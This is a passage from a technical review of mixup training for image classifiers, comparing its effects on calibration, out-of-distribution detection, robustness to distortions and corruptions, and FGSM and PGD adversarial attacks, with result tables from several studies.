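To find the cause, Pinto and colleagues blended 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes in 20 proportions and measured the entropy of the WideResNet's predictions. Entropy was low at every proportion after ordinary training and higher at almost every proportion after mixup, even when the blend was nearly a clean image. With RegMixup, entropy was low near the clean images and high in between, as in the last row of the invented example.

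They argue that mixup networks are never trained on a clean image and so learn to assign low confidence to every input. This is overstated, since at α = 0.3 more than a quarter of blends are at least 99% one image. A more likely reason is again that the soft labels of nearby blends also lower confidence on clean images.

Mixup lowered AUROC more where it had caused underconfidence. The mixup networks trained on CIFAR-10 needed temperatures of 0.73 and 0.82, which raise confidence, and mixup lowered their AUROC by 4.6 points on average. Those trained on CIFAR-100 needed temperatures above 1, and their AUROC fell by 2.0 points.

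Pinto and colleagues scored mixup by entropy but most other methods by the overall size of the logits, choosing whichever score suited each method. This weakens the comparison, because the gaps between methods might be somewhat different if all were scored the same way.

### Results from 2025

Luo and colleagues used entropy for every method. Their AUROC values also show harm on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100:

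| Method | CIFAR-10, shown CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, shown Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100, shown CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, shown Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 86.7% | 88.1% | 76.4% | 80.1% |
| Label smoothing | 75.2% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 77.5% |
| Mixup | 82.1% | 84.1% | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| RegMixup | 87.8% | 87.5% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| RankMixup | 87.8% | 88.9% | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| CSM | 91.8% | 91.1% | 79.0% | 80.5% |

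Label smoothing, which softens every label regardless of the image, did worst in all four columns. CSM, which trains on generated images between two classes, was clearly best on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the mixup variants were within about 3 points of each other, and the table doesn't include the variation between runs.

Ni and colleagues' results with WideResNets suggest the opposite. With α = 0.2, mixup lowered average confidence on unfamiliar datasets by 4 to 24 points in all six pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They don't report AUROC for mixup, but their ECE values allow a rough check, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE.

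The ordinary CIFAR-100 network's average confidence was 83.2% on unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 and at most 92.4% on familiar images, a gap of at most 9.2 points. The mixup network's was 59.3% on CIFAR-10 images and at least 72.5% on familiar images, a gap of at least 13.2 points. If the same networks produced both sets of figures, the gap widened in five of the six pairings, which means mixup lowered confidence more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. However, a wider gap between averages doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC.

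The results may disagree because the ordinary networks were not equally overconfident to begin with. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network of Ni and colleagues had an ECE of 21.6%, while the same design had a calibration error of 5.3% in the experiments of Pinto and colleagues. Mixup can lower a very overconfident network's confidence on unfamiliar images further before it starts to blur the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

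BalCAL, which combines two classifiers to correct both overconfidence and underconfidence, raised average AUROC from 67.1% to 81.3% for networks trained on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the gains were about 1.5 points or less.

### Rotated, sheared and rescaled images

Distorted images still have a right answer, so accuracy matters again. Verma and colleagues trained PreActResNet-34 on normal CIFAR-100 images and tested it on distortions it had not seen in training:

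| Test images | Ordinary training | Input mixup, α = 1 | Manifold Mixup, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 76.4% | 79.5% | 81.6% |
| Rotated by up to 20° | 53.0% | 55.6% | 60.1% |
| Sheared by up to 28.6° | 55.9% | 58.2% | 62.9% |
| Enlarged from the central 80% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 52.7% |
| Enlarged from the central 60% | 12.7% | 13.8% | 11.5% |
| Shrunk from a 120% frame | 43.2% | 60.0% | 63.6% |
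| Shrunk from a 140% frame | 19.3% | 41.8% | 45.3% |

Manifold Mixup was the most accurate method on 13 of the 17 distortions tested, all except the three strongest enlargements and the strongest shrinking. Input mixup's gains on rotated and sheared images are slightly smaller than its gain on undistorted ones, so they may only reflect a better classifier. Both methods helped far more with shrunken images, which have a black border. Verma and colleagues did not measure confidence on any of these images.

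### Blur, noise and other corruption

Pinto and colleagues measured both accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, copies of the test sets with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Their calibration error works like ECE but puts equal numbers of images in each bin. The values are again for ordinary training, mixup and RegMixup, without temperature scaling:

| Network, corrupted test set | Accuracy | Calibration error |
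|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10-C | 76.6 / 81.7 / 83.1% | 15.9 / 7.9 / 8.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10-C | 75.2 / 78.6 / 81.2% | 17.3 / 11.4 / 11.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100-C | 52.5 / 57.0 / 59.4% | 17.4 / 16.5 / 10.5% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100-C | 50.6 / 54.0 / 57.6% | 25.2 / 21.5 / 13.7% |

Mixup improved both measures in every row. If the networks were overconfident throughout, mixup lowered their average confidence by about 3 points on CIFAR-10-C but did not noticeably lower it on CIFAR-100-C, so most of the improvement came from fewer mistakes.

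Lowering confidence on all images can improve calibration on corrupted ones, even though it doesn't help to detect unseen classes. Suppose blur reduces the accuracy of two networks from 96% to 80% but doesn't change their confidence, which is always 98% for the first and 90% for the second. On blurred images, the first is overconfident by 18 points and the second by only 10, although the second was underconfident by 6 points on sharp images. The second has a smaller calibration error on blurred images because its confidence is lower on every image, so the smaller error isn't evidence that it detects blur.

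Temperature scaling, fitted on ordinary images, removes much of this advantage. Pinto and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on four altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet. Mixup had a lower calibration error than ordinary training on all four before scaling, but on only two after scaling. On sketches, for example, mixup reduced the error from 22.9% to 18.3% before scaling, but after scaling its error was 15.3%, compared with 14.5% for ordinary training.

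On the corrupted CIFAR sets, mixup kept its lead after temperature scaling in three of four cases. One of these is doubtful because the WideResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C is 7.93% both before and after scaling with a temperature of 0.73.

### A shift in the Gaussian model

In the two-class Gaussian model, Zhang and colleagues prove that mixup can still lower ECE when the test classes have a different centre $\theta'$, provided that

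$$(\theta'-\theta^*)^{\top}\theta^* \le \frac{p}{2n}$$

The condition, which they describe as a limit on the size of the shift, fails only if the shift moves the classes further apart along their original direction, making them easier to classify. If the classes move closer together, the left side is negative and the condition always holds.

In the earlier example with $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 = 2$, $p/n = 1$ and α = 1, mixup reduced ECE from 4.1% to zero on unshifted data. If both centres move halfway toward zero, accuracy falls to 71.8%, and numerical integration gives an ECE of 15.5% without mixup and 10.4% with it. Calibration now requires weights a third of their original size, but mixup can shrink them only to half, however large α is. The shift also can't be predicted from the training data.

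### Adversarial attacks

An *adversarial attack* changes an image slightly, often invisibly, so that the network misclassifies it. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) does this in a single step. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$$

Verma and colleagues measured accuracy under this attack. The last column gives results from earlier work on networks that trained on multi-step attacks:

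| Dataset | Ordinary training | Input mixup | Manifold Mixup | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.32% | 71.51% | 77.50% | 56.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | not given | 40.7% | 44.96% | not given |
| SVHN | 21.49% | 56.98% | 65.91% | 72.80% |

Both kinds of blending helped greatly, but they don't protect against stronger attacks. For example, Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve accuracy under *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many small steps, recomputes the slope after each one and keeps the total change within a limit.

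Verma and colleagues expected this, because blending constrains the network only along the directions between training examples, while an attacker can choose any direction. For input mixup, the steepness penalty that Carratino and colleagues derived grows with the square of how much blends vary in a given direction. Photographs differ a lot in broad areas of light and colour but little in fine, noise-like patterns. If they differ 100 times less along such a pattern, the penalty on a given slope in that direction is 10,000 times weaker. The network can therefore stay steep there, and an attack that repeatedly follows the slope can exploit it.

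Verma and colleagues also ran PGD for 200 steps with no limit on the total change, to check that the single-step results were not due to misleading gradients, which can make a network look robust. Accuracy fell to 1% with input mixup and 0% with Manifold Mixup. An unlimited attack should defeat any network, so these figures don't measure resistance to small changes.

*Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* confirms that mixup protects poorly against PGD. Across several test settings, networks misclassified more than 99% of attacked images with input mixup and 97% to 99.6% with Manifold Mixup. Under FGSM, error rates were 67% to 89% with input mixup and 56% to 89% with Manifold Mixup, so protection against this single-step attack was much weaker than Verma and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. All these attack tests measured errors but not confidence,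 so they don't show whether mixup makes networks less confident in their wrong answers.
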